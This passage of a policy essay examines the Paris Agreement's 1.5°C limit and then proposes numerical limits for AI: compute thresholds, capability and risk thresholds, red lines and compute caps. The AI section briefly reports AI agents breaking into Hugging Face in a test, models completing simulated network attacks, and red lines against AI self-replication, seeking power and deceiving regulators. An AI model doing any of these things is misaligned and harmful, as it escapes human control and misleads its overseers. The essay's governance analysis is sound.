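This pattern is evidence against a large direct effect of the goal. A tonne of CO2 from a cement works uses up as much of the carbon budget as a tonne from a power station, so investors guided by a temperature limit should have moved money into both. In heavy industry, where the transition is still in its early stages, the commission credits progress to carbon pricing led by Europe. The EU began pricing carbon in 2005, ten years before the Paris Agreement.

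Financial markets offer a more precise test, because the treaty's adoption has an exact date. In an event study, researchers use a share's usual relationship with the market to predict its return, then attribute the difference between the actual and predicted returns, called the abnormal return, to the event. Tobias Kruse, Myra Mohnen and Misato Sato did this for the days after the Paris conference, using data on how much of each company's revenue came from green products. Shares in companies that sold such products gained more than predicted.

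That week is unusually hard to interpret. The conference ended on Saturday 12 December 2015. By the following Wednesday, US congressional leaders had agreed to extend tax credits for wind and solar power, and the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates for the first time in nearly a decade. The tax credits were a good reason for American solar stocks to rise that week even without the treaty.

In *Blind to carbon risk?* (2020), Irene Monasterolo and Luca de Angelis looked at a longer period, comparing low-carbon and carbon-intensive stock market indices for the EU, the United States and the world before and after the agreement. Systematic risk, the part of a share's risk that comes from swings in the whole market, fell consistently for low-carbon indices. Most carbon-intensive indices reacted mildly. The researchers concluded that investors had begun to find clean companies more attractive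 but were not yet penalising dirty ones.

Banks began to charge some fossil fuel companies more for loans. Manthos Delis, Kathrin de Greiff and colleagues compared loans to companies with different amounts of fossil fuel reserves in countries with different climate policies. They found that banks charged for the risk that climate policy would make reserves worthless only after 2015. In the 2018 version of the paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's exposure to this risk raised its interest rate by about 0.16 percentage points, or $160,000 a year on a $100 million loan. An increase of that size would be unlikely to stop a profitable oilfield. Torsten Ehlers, Frank Packer and de Greiff later found a smaller increase, of a few hundredths of a percentage point, for companies with high direct emissions.

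A study of corporate bonds by Lee Seltzer, Laura Starks and Qifei Zhu comes closest to showing how such an effect works. After the Paris agreement, American companies with poor environmental records got lower credit ratings and paid more to borrow than others, especially if they operated in states with strict environmental enforcement. Investors seem to have cared about the treaty because they expected it to lead to local rules.

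Share returns over several years are harder to interpret. Suppose a coal company pays shareholders $5 a year indefinitely:

share price = yearly payment ÷ return that investors require

If investors require 8%, the share is worth $62.50. If they become worried about climate policy and require 9%, its price falls at once to about $55.60, a loss of 11%. Anyone who buys at the new price earns 9% a year. The same worry therefore causes a low return in the week of the news and higher returns afterwards.

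Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found that among American companies between 2005 and 2017, each standard deviation of additional emissions was associated with annual returns about 2 to 4 percentage points higher, depending on the scope of the emissions. In a later study of 14,400 companies in 77 countries, they found a similar premium in most of the countries. The premium was larger in countries with stricter climate policies, and it grew as investors became more aware of climate risk.

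Other economists doubt that the premium exists. Jitendra Aswani, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal pointed out that data suppliers estimate many companies' emissions from their size and sales. When they used only figures that companies had disclosed, the link between emissions and returns disappeared. Shaojun Zhang noted that emissions figures come out many months after the year they cover, and that a company with surprisingly good sales has both higher emissions and a higher share price. After allowing for the delay, she found that carbon-intensive American companies had earned lower returns than others in recent years.

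There are several reasons to expect a weak signal. Countries had published most of their pledges months before the Paris conference, so investors already expected much of the agreement. Oil prices had also fallen by more than half since mid-2014, which affected oil companies far more than a treaty without penalties could. Finally, all the companies faced the same event on the same date, so even with thousands of shares in a sample, researchers cannot separate the effect of the temperature limits from that of everything else in the text.

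### The spread of net-zero targets

Governments' expectations changed more visibly. In mid-2019 countries with some form of net-zero target produced about a sixth of the world's economic output, according to the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group. Three years later the share was above 90%.

UNEP's 2024 report counted 101 parties with such targets, covering about 82% of greenhouse gas emissions. Only 28 had put the target into law. Another 56 had it in a policy document, and 17 had only a senior official's announcement. The United States has since abandoned its target, which lowers the coverage to about 70%.

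The influence of the 1.5°C limit is clearest in the choice of 2050 as the date for net zero. Britain had planned to cut emissions by 80% by that year and the EU by 80 to 95%, both with 2°C in mind. In November 2018, seven weeks after the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, the European Commission proposed net zero by 2050. Britain adopted the same target the following June. If governments had agreed only on 2°C, they could have kept their old targets and still claimed that science supported them.

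Cheaper technology may also partly explain why Britain moved from an 80% target to net zero. In 2019 the government's advisers estimated that reaching net zero would cost 1 to 2% of national output in 2050, the same cost Parliament had accepted for the 80% target in 2008. The 1.5°C limit gave ministers a reason to adopt a stricter target, and falling prices let them do so without raising the expected cost.

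Stricter policy has followed some targets. After EU leaders endorsed net zero in December 2019, the EU raised its 2030 target from a 40% cut to 55% and then tightened its carbon market to match. Germany raised its 2030 target after the constitutional court's ruling. But governments, like companies, may adopt strict targets because they already want to act, so the order of events does not prove that the targets caused the policies.

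Most targets are less credible. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues rated 35 national net-zero targets on whether they were legally binding, whether a credible plan supported them and whether current policies were already reducing emissions. The researchers had little confidence in about nine out of ten.

### Ambition or promises

Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports UNEP's claim that the Paris Agreement played a key role in lowering projected warming and in spurring renewable energy, policies and targets. Warming projections fell after 2015, clean energy grew faster than expected, and governments that cited 1.5°C set stricter targets. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) also reports UNEP's finding that climate policies have cut emissions in many places. This evidence is mostly circumstantial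 and doesn't show what governments would have done without the agreement.

The timing fits the sceptical case better. Governments made most of their net-zero promises between 2019 and 2021. If these had led to new policies, warming projections based on current policies should have fallen afterwards. Climate Action Tracker's estimate was 2.7°C in 2021 and still is. Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports the group's conclusion that progress has stalled for a fifth year. UNEP's estimate of warming if every net-zero pledge is met has also fallen only from 2.2°C to 2.1°C in five years.

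The latest pledges are too weak even for the looser limit of 2°C. If countries carry them out in full, emissions will fall by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's scenario for staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut, and its scenario for returning to 1.5°C requires 45%. Governments evidently do not calculate their pledges from either limit.

Five years is a short time to judge a target set thirty years ahead, since power stations and car factories last for decades. Pandemic debts, two wars that disrupted energy supplies and a hostile American government also made new policies harder to pass. Without the promises, current policies might have become weaker. That defence is plausible for Europe, where targets are law and courts can enforce them, but less so for countries that have only announced their targets in speeches.

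The 2°C limit and the pledge cycle might have produced much of the change since 2015 without the stricter 1.5°C goal, and cheap solar power would have spread under almost any treaty. But without the 1.5°C goal, it is much harder to explain why so many governments chose the middle of the century for net zero. Those promises, if kept, would reduce projected warming by about half a degree, from 2.6°C to 2.1°C, according to UNEP's figures. Most of the governments that made them have not yet passed the laws needed to keep them.

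## What happens to a limit once the world passes it

Until 2026, most official assessments held that governments could still keep warming to 1.5°C if they acted fast enough (The Indian Express, *Breach of 1.5 degree Celsius temperature threshold now 'unavoidable'*). UNEP abandoned that position on 2 September in its report *Limiting Overshoot*. According to *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target, UN Declares* (Anderson, 2026), the report found only one path that still fit the remaining carbon budget, with CO2 emissions falling steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. In October, UNEP called a larger breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable" in its annual emissions report.

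In November 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C "inevitable" in a message the United Nations published as *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are 'Rewriting the Rules' of Energy* (2025). Later that month Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, told delegates at COP30 in Brazil that 1.5°C was still "within reach". Both statements can be true only if "within reach" includes returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it.

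"Overshoot" implies a later return below the limit, so nobody will know for decades whether the world has overshot the limit or exceeded it for good. A government that uses the term today is promising that its successors will bring the temperature back down.

### How high and for how long

On the lowest path in UNEP's October report, warming has a two-in-three chance of peaking no higher than 1.7 to 1.8°C, around 2050. It has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This path requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall by about 6% a year until 2035, according to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). By comparison, fossil CO2 emissions fell by roughly 5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy.

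Scientists hope to limit the time above 1.5°C to a few decades, according to Common Dreams' *With Planet Set to Overshoot 1.5°C Threshold, Emissions Must Still Be Cut*. But by UNEP's dates, warming would pass 1.5°C around 2030 and return to that level in 2100, an overshoot of about 70 years.

Cooling is much slower than warming. Anderson reports UNEP's estimate that a decade of warming at the current rate of 0.27°C could take 50 years to reverse, even under optimistic assumptions. On that estimate, temperatures would fall by about 0.05°C per decade, and a drop from 1.8 to 1.5°C would take about 55 years.

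Warming would probably peak above 1.8°C even if governments carried out all their pledges and net-zero targets, although news accounts of the September report give that figure. According to the same accounts, a 1.8°C peak requires roughly halving emissions by 2035, far more than the pledges would achieve. The October report's figure for the same case is 2.1°C.

### What a return would take

Reaching net zero CO2 emissions stops most further warming but does little to lower the temperature. To lower it, people have to remove more CO2 from the air than they emit, which is called net-negative emissions. Geden and Reisinger conclude in *Overshoot* that returning to 1.5°C this century requires warming to peak well below 2°C and net-negative CO2 emissions to continue for a long time afterwards.

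UNEP estimates that every 200 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.1°C. If removing CO2 cools the world as much as emitting it warms it, each 0.1°C of overshoot means removing about 200 billion tonnes. People currently remove about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, mostly by planting and managing forests. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that this would have to reach 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050 for a chance of meeting the 1.5°C limit in 2100. The table shows how long each rate would take, assuming that all other CO2 emissions have already stopped:

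| Peak warming (°C) | CO2 to remove (billion tonnes) | Years at 2.2 billion tonnes a year | Years at 8.75 billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 200 | 91 | 23 |
| 1.7 | 400 | 182 | 46 |
| 1.8 | 600 | 273 | 69 |
| 2.1 | 1,200 | 545 | 137 |

UNEP's figure of 320 billion tonnes for its lowest path is smaller than the table suggests. One likely reason is that cutting methane would also lower the temperature, because methane breaks down in about a decade. UNEP also states the peak for a two-in-three chance but the return for an even chance, so the expected fall in temperature is smaller than 0.2 to 0.3°C.

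Governments plan to remove less carbon dioxide than the scenarios require. Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *The CDR gap*, put the shortfall at 0.3 billion tonnes a year in 2030, 1.2 billion in 2035 and 5.2 billion in 2050. Because the shortfall is small at first, a government could rely on removals for years before anyone could show that it was failing to deliver them.

Cost also limits how much CO2 can be removed. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* estimates that, for a very high overshoot, removal could account for 20 to 40% of all spending on the energy system from 2050, a share it considers probably unsustainable. Warming also makes some removal methods less reliable, for example when forests burn. UNEP therefore expects removals to lower the temperature by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century, according to Argus Media's *World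 to exceed 1.5°C rise in 'next few years'* (2026). If warming peaks at 2.1°C, a return to 1.5°C by 2100 is very unlikely.

### What would not come back

Some harm would ease as temperatures fell. Heatwaves, for example, would become less frequent and less intense. Other losses would be permanent, or would last far longer than the overshoot:

- Seas would go on rising for centuries, and parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet may already have passed the point at which their loss becomes irreversible.
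- Extinct species would not return, and ecosystems that had collapsed could not easily re-form.
- Nobody could simply recover the carbon that thawing permafrost had released.

More than 80% of tropical reefs bleached between 2023 and 2025, and UNEP now sees only "a low possibility" that warm-water corals will survive this century under any scenario. The experts in the UN dialogue of 2013 to 2015 had thought that up to half of reefs might survive at 1.5°C. If UNEP is right, the 1.5°C limit that island states fought for was too high to save their reefs.

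UNEP expects the sea to rise by another 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050, which would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific and make more groundwater salty. It writes that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

These losses depend on how far the temperature rises above the limit and how long it stays there. Ice sheets melt slowly, so they would lose much less ice in 20 years at 1.7°C than in 70 years. A higher peak also makes it more likely that some system will pass a threshold before the cooling begins.

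### Does the duty to meet 1.5°C lapse?

AOSIS responded to UNEP's September report the same day with *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026). The alliance insists that 1.5°C is still the "North Star", citing the Paris Agreement and the ICJ's opinion. It wants governments to keep the overshoot small and bring the temperature back below the limit as fast as possible. UNEP agrees that the 1.5°C goal stands. Mirey Atallah, who coordinated the report, said that people must now see it as a goal to approach "from above rather than below", according to The Indian Express' *UNEP says 1.5°C 'overshoot' is now unavoidable*.

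The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj had argued for this position in Project Syndicate in June 2024. He acknowledged that 1.5°C was a political target and that the odds against staying below it were seven to one even if governments met every pledge. But the risks behind a safety limit remain after the limit is exceeded. Countries also have a duty under the treaty to show their "highest possible ambition", whatever the current temperature. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rogelj and Lavanya Rajamani, a professor of international law at Oxford, argued that pursuing 1.5°C remains a legal and ethical imperative.

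This argument is strong on the duty to cut emissions. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement has no clause that ends the effort towards 1.5°C once warming exceeds it, and countries that have missed the limit by 0.1°C can still avoid missing it by 0.3°C. But the duty is now much vaguer, because "as small and short as possible" depends on what each government considers possible, whereas "below 1.5°C" is a test the world can fail. Debra Roberts, a lead author of the September report, suggested 1.8°C as a "kind of maximum" because responses become much less feasible beyond it, but governments have not adopted her figure.

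### Replacing the temperature with other goals

Bill Gates, who has put billions of dollars into global health and clean energy, argued in an October 2025 memo, published before COP30, that temperature was not the best measure of progress on climate change. He wrote that climate change was a serious problem but would not end civilisation. He wanted governments and donors to judge climate spending by how much it reduced suffering, especially in the poorest countries, through better health, farming and access to energy. Rich countries were cutting foreign aid at the time, and he feared that vaccines and emissions cuts would compete for money.

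Gates still wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming avoided would be hugely beneficial. His argument resembles Hulme's complaint that a single global number crowds out attention to poverty and health. It is also a useful corrective for donors, because a clinic or a drought-resistant crop can save lives in a poor country within a few years, while cutting that country's tiny emissions would barely affect the global temperature.

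A measure of human welfare has a serious gap as a replacement for the limit. Under a high-emissions scenario, UNEP expects food production to fall by up to 14% by 2050, with the risk of malnutrition concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Central America. The welfare of the poorest therefore depends partly on how much everyone else emits. A large emitter could fund clinics abroad while burning more coal at home, and the harm would take decades to show up in the measure.

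Governments could instead replace 1.5°C with a higher limit. The lowest peak in the latest scenarios is about 1.7°C, according to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), so they could still meet a limit of 1.7°C. Governments could then be judged again on whether they stayed within the limit, and planners would have a more realistic figure to use. But governments that had seen the limit rise once would have reason to expect it to rise again, which would weaken the new number as a focal point. The island states would also have to agree to the change, and they have strong reasons to refuse.

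### A limit that bends

Geden had complained that politicians kept the temperature target while postponing the work of meeting it, and overshoot gives them another way to do so. In a 2017 article in *Nature Geoscience*, he and the economist Andreas Löschel argued that governments should define how far and for how long temperatures may exceed a target.

*The Show Must Go On?* (Steig, Lövbrand and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a special issue of *Global Environmental Politics*, lists "normalizing overshoot and climate disaster" among four practices that it says keep the Paris system going despite its failures. Another is to promise future improvements. When UNEP reports a gap between pledges and limits, governments respond by promising better pledges, but only 64 of 196 parties had submitted new ones by the extended deadline of September 2025.

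The article helps to explain why repeated failure has not discredited the limit. It is less convincing as a reason to stop talking about overshoot, because governments that had dropped 1.5°C would face even less pressure. But some of the limit's strongest supporters share part of the concern. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics criticises the September report for hardly mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels.

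Geden and Reisinger's conclusion suggests checking whether a country that says it will return to 1.5°C has a target for net-negative emissions. Most governments plan only as far as net zero. Going further would reopen the dispute over fair shares. If UNEP's 320 billion tonnes were divided by population, Germany's share would be 1%, or 3.2 billion tonnes, which is more than five years of its current CO2 emissions. Dividing them by past fossil emissions would raise its share to 5%, or 16 billion tonnes, about 27 years' worth.

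### Antalya, November 2026

Governments had a chance to settle some of this at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. It was due to end on 20 November but continued until the 22nd, making it the longest COP so far, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an overall political statement called the Antalya Pact, with a short text for the parties to the 1992 convention and a longer one for the parties to the Paris Agreement.

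In the final draft, the presidency reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that temperatures would probably exceed it in the coming years. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports that the draft also called for limiting the size and length of the overshoot. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, describes two main 2035 aims for doing so: supplying 35% of the energy that consumers use as electricity, and expanding carbon capture to billions of tonnes a year. Current capacity is only about 50 million tonnes. Most of it traps CO2 at factories and gas plants, which avoids emissions but does not lower the amount already in the air.

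The draft did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed at COP28 in Dubai to "transition away" from them. The EU rejected it, objecting that it risked backtracking on earlier pledges and gave the impression that carbon capture could substitute for emissions cuts. The UK, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others also rejected the draft, and the pact failed for lack of consensus.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the pact's collapse in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network. They report that the EU threatened to walk out and claimed that 130 countries supported a fossil fuel roadmap. By their count, more than 100 developing countries did not support the roadmap, including the Arab and African groups. Many were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. One delegate called the EU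 hypocritical for seeking gas from Africa while demanding a phase-out.

Much of this account comes from unnamed sources, and the EU was not alone, since Panama and the Marshall Islands were also opposed. But by this account, some island states in AOSIS backed the roadmap and others opposed it, though all had supported 1.5°C for years.

The other main dispute was over money. Governments had already promised to triple funding for adaptation by 2035, but at Antalya they could not agree on the baseline for measuring the increase. Goals based on human welfare, such as those Gates prefers, would probably run into the same difficulty once they required specific payments.

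In Paris the 1.5°C limit had been worth fighting over because large emitters resisted it. By 2026 the limit itself did not divide the conference, because oil exporters and island states could both accept a text that reaffirmed it without obliging anyone to stop producing or burning fuel. The EU used the limit as a standard, arguing that a pact without a commitment on fossil fuels was an inadequate response to it. This argument helped the EU justify rejecting a weak text but did not persuade its opponents to accept a stronger one.

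The Paris Agreement still contains the limit after the collapse, and the decisions from Glasgow and Dubai that the ICJ relied on still stand. But the parties also failed to agree on extending their work programme on emissions cuts or on guidance for national pledges, both of which affect what countries do more directly than another reaffirmation would have. Around 80 countries signed up to the 35% electricity target outside the formal talks, and growing coalitions are promoting roadmaps for moving away from fossil fuels. These groups can move faster because they do not need everyone's consent, but the countries most opposed to a phase-out can stay out of them.

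## Proposed numerical limits for AI, and the case for them

Governments at Antalya had an agreed temperature limit to argue about. They have no such limit for AI, and some researchers and campaigners want one. AI may become more dangerous gradually, model by model, without a disaster clear enough to force a response. Governments would then have no obvious moment to act and no way to judge whether they had done enough. An agreed numerical limit could give them both.

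In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner draws on experience to compare climate change with AI. The campaigner credits the 2°C and 1.5°C limits with focusing minds and giving advocates a standard to hold governments to. Crises did less than people hoped, and neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced change in proportion to the problem. The campaigner sees the same pattern in the reaction to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the shock, commentators pointed out that it was a test with the guardrails switched off, and news coverage moved on.

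The campaigner thinks AI safety needs a broader movement more than it needs a numerical limit, and doubts that anyone can find the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous. That doubt doesn't necessarily rule out a limit, since governments chose 2°C without knowing the exact point at which warming becomes dangerous.

It took 35 years to get from Nordhaus's guess to the Cancún decision, but there may be less time to set limits for AI. Resources' *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence* calls AI "climate change on steroids", partly because some experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, therefore urges governments to adopt imperfect interim thresholds and improve them later, as regulators of radiology and food safety have done when data were scarce.

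### Four places to set a limit

The chain of causes from AI development to possible harm is much like the one from emissions to climate damage. Developers use computing power to train a model, training gives the model abilities, and those abilities can lead to harm. Limits set early in the chain apply to things that are easier to measure, but limits set later are closer to what people care about.

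| Limit on AI | What it restricts | Closest climate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Calculations used to train a model | The size above which a factory needs an emissions permit |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | A warming level |
| Risk threshold | The probability of a stated harm | The damage people will tolerate, such as the German council's 5% of world output |
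| Red line | A prohibited use, behaviour or ability | A ban on new coal plants |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The company developing the model must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

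California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

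Neither law bans models that exceed its threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard that should rise over time, so that it covers only a few of the most advanced systems. A rising threshold is reasonable for selecting which models to regulate, but it would not work as a limit, just as a temperature limit would be useless if it rose with the temperature.

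The same figure can also cover different stages of training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large initial training run, whereas SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. Any international threshold would need a common definition, much as the 2°C limit needed a baseline.

A 2023 US executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP, as a threshold for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold in an international agreement would be harder for one government to abolish.

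### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of the policies include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

The companies set different thresholds. For cyberattacks, OpenAI has a "High" threshold for models that can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Its "Critical" threshold includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

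Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero. No model from before 2026 completed the attack. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the researchers require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success puts it above zero and would still trigger the safeguards. They also want to set a fixed computing budget for the test, because models get further with more computing power.

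The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets companies set their own risk tiers. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), companies following the code should define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Like the temperature limits, that tier gives people a limit to discuss before the model reaches it.

### A risk threshold, worked through

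Regulators in other industries have long set limits on how likely a disaster can be. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

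They also point out that a limit for one part of a risk has to be stricter than a limit for the whole. US regulators once set a limit of 0.00003 for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then replaced the three limits with a single one of 0.0001, roughly their sum.

The same reasoning can turn a limit for society into one for a developer. Suppose people accept a one-in-a-million chance each year that AI causes an event that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that they divide this equally among three dangers (biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI) and among five developers:

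limit per developer and danger = yearly limit ÷ (number of dangers × number of developers)

1. Dividing by three dangers leaves 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year for biological attacks.
2. Dividing by five developers leaves 6.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 15 million, for each.
3. If one group attempts such an attack every ten years, a developer's models may raise that group's chance of success by at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 1.5 million.
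4. The developer estimates which abilities would raise the chance by more than that, and makes them its capability threshold.

Nobody can yet estimate such small changes reliably, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. The result also depends heavily on which industry supplies the starting figure:

| Standard for 1,000 deaths | Yearly limit | Limit per developer and danger |
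|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Netherlands, nuclear power | 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 10⁻¹¹ | 6.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Equal division among developers is a choice, as it is among countries. If a sixth developer joined, the other five would each lose a sixth of their allowance, and they might argue that a newcomer with few users should get less than an equal share.

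Anterola and colleagues use expected damage instead of deaths. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtract the damage that would occur without AI. With their figures, a developer whose model can carry out the whole simulated attack would have to reduce the model's exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow to stay within SB 53's $1 billion threshold. That implies that public access would add about $67 billion of damage a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015).

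The researchers call their inputs illustrative, and SB 53's figure applies to a single incident, not to a year. But the calculation shows how a risk threshold could restrict who may use a model without banning the model.

So far these limits are mainly proposals. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests, as an example, a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, but reports that no developer explicitly sets such a limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

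### Red lines and the 2026 deadline

A red line prohibits something outright instead of setting an acceptable amount. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a consensus statement in Beijing with five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
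- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These are easier to understand than 10²⁶ FLOP, but inspectors would still need a measure of what "substantially" and "unduly" mean.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It does not specify the red lines. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

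Governments had made little visible progress by the summer of 2026. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations in June, including one on a safer digital space for minors, but none mentioned the group's own reporting framework for AI developers, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In July GPD (2026), a digital rights group, was still asking governments to commit to red lines. Its examples included mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing, none of which is on the Beijing list. The EU already bans some of these uses. An international agreement would have to reconcile GPD's list with the Beijing list or choose between them.

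### Hard caps, and the missing budget

Some proposals would ban exceeding a compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty based partly on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight later proposals for controlling AI hardware internationally, some of which specify a compute threshold.

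*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one of the strictest limits. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and monitor training from 10²² FLOP. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre gives as an example a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and a separate limit on how fast a finished model may run.

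The draft agreement estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, which gives a sense of scale:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips needed for a ten-week run | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | Banned under the 2025 draft agreement |
| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | Extra duties under the EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | Duties under SB 53 |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | Banned in Aguirre's example |

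The two caps differ by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, the carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C is about eight times the budget for 1.5°C.

These caps apply to each model separately, so a developer could train any number of models just below them. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closer to a budget. It proposes a limit on the total compute available for high-stakes training in a given period, with permits that developers could trade, as companies do in the EU's carbon market. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. For example, if the safest developers needed half the standard number of permits, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use permits for only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

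*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) applies the same model to AI, but its aim is to encourage efficiency, wider access and sustainability. Neither proposal sets a cumulative total like a carbon budget, and nobody has shown that the harm from AI depends on all the compute ever used, the way warming depends on total CO2 emissions.

A cumulative budget would make more sense for risk, because small yearly risks add up. If people accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe over 50 years, they could allow about 0.02% a year. Developers who took a 0.1% risk in each of the first five years would use up half the budget, leaving about 0.011% a year for the other 45.

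### Why advocates want a shared number

A company that has just trained an expensive model has a strong incentive to judge its risks acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit chosen beforehand makes this harder, although it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. The limit is a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's earlier policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk without setting a threshold, and the 2026 version dropped the category. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for failing to meet a common standard.

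A shared limit also makes it easier to compare developers. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, warns that incompatible schemes make it hard to see how much each developer adds to the overall risk. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which a company with weak thresholds pressures stricter rivals to loosen theirs. This argument is stronger for AI than for climate in one respect, because an inspector could check a handful of leading developers far more easily than billions of emitters.

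Comparisons over time need a fixed baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the expected risks from their rivals' models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Climate scientists avoid a similar problem by measuring warming from a fixed baseline. If they measured it only from the previous year, it would never reach 1.5°C.

Advocates also want countries that build no frontier models to have a say. Koessler and colleagues note that AI could cause harm anywhere in the world, so these countries share the danger, much as small islands share the effects of other countries' emissions. Christoph would use money from permit auctions to help them pay for their own auditors. The 166 experts polled in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

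The small island states won their temperature limit in a forum that decides by consensus. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the AI summits with the climate COPs. However, the summits give small states much less leverage. At the 2025 Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, and the other governments adopted it without them.

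## Objections to numerical limits for AI, and how far they hold

A temperature limit can guide emissions policy because warming is nearly proportional to total CO2 emissions. Nobody has found a similarly stable relationship between training compute and what AI models can do. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

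### A threshold that drifts

Suppose developers make training three to six times as efficient every year. The compute needed for a given ability is then:

compute after t years = compute today ÷ (yearly gain)^t

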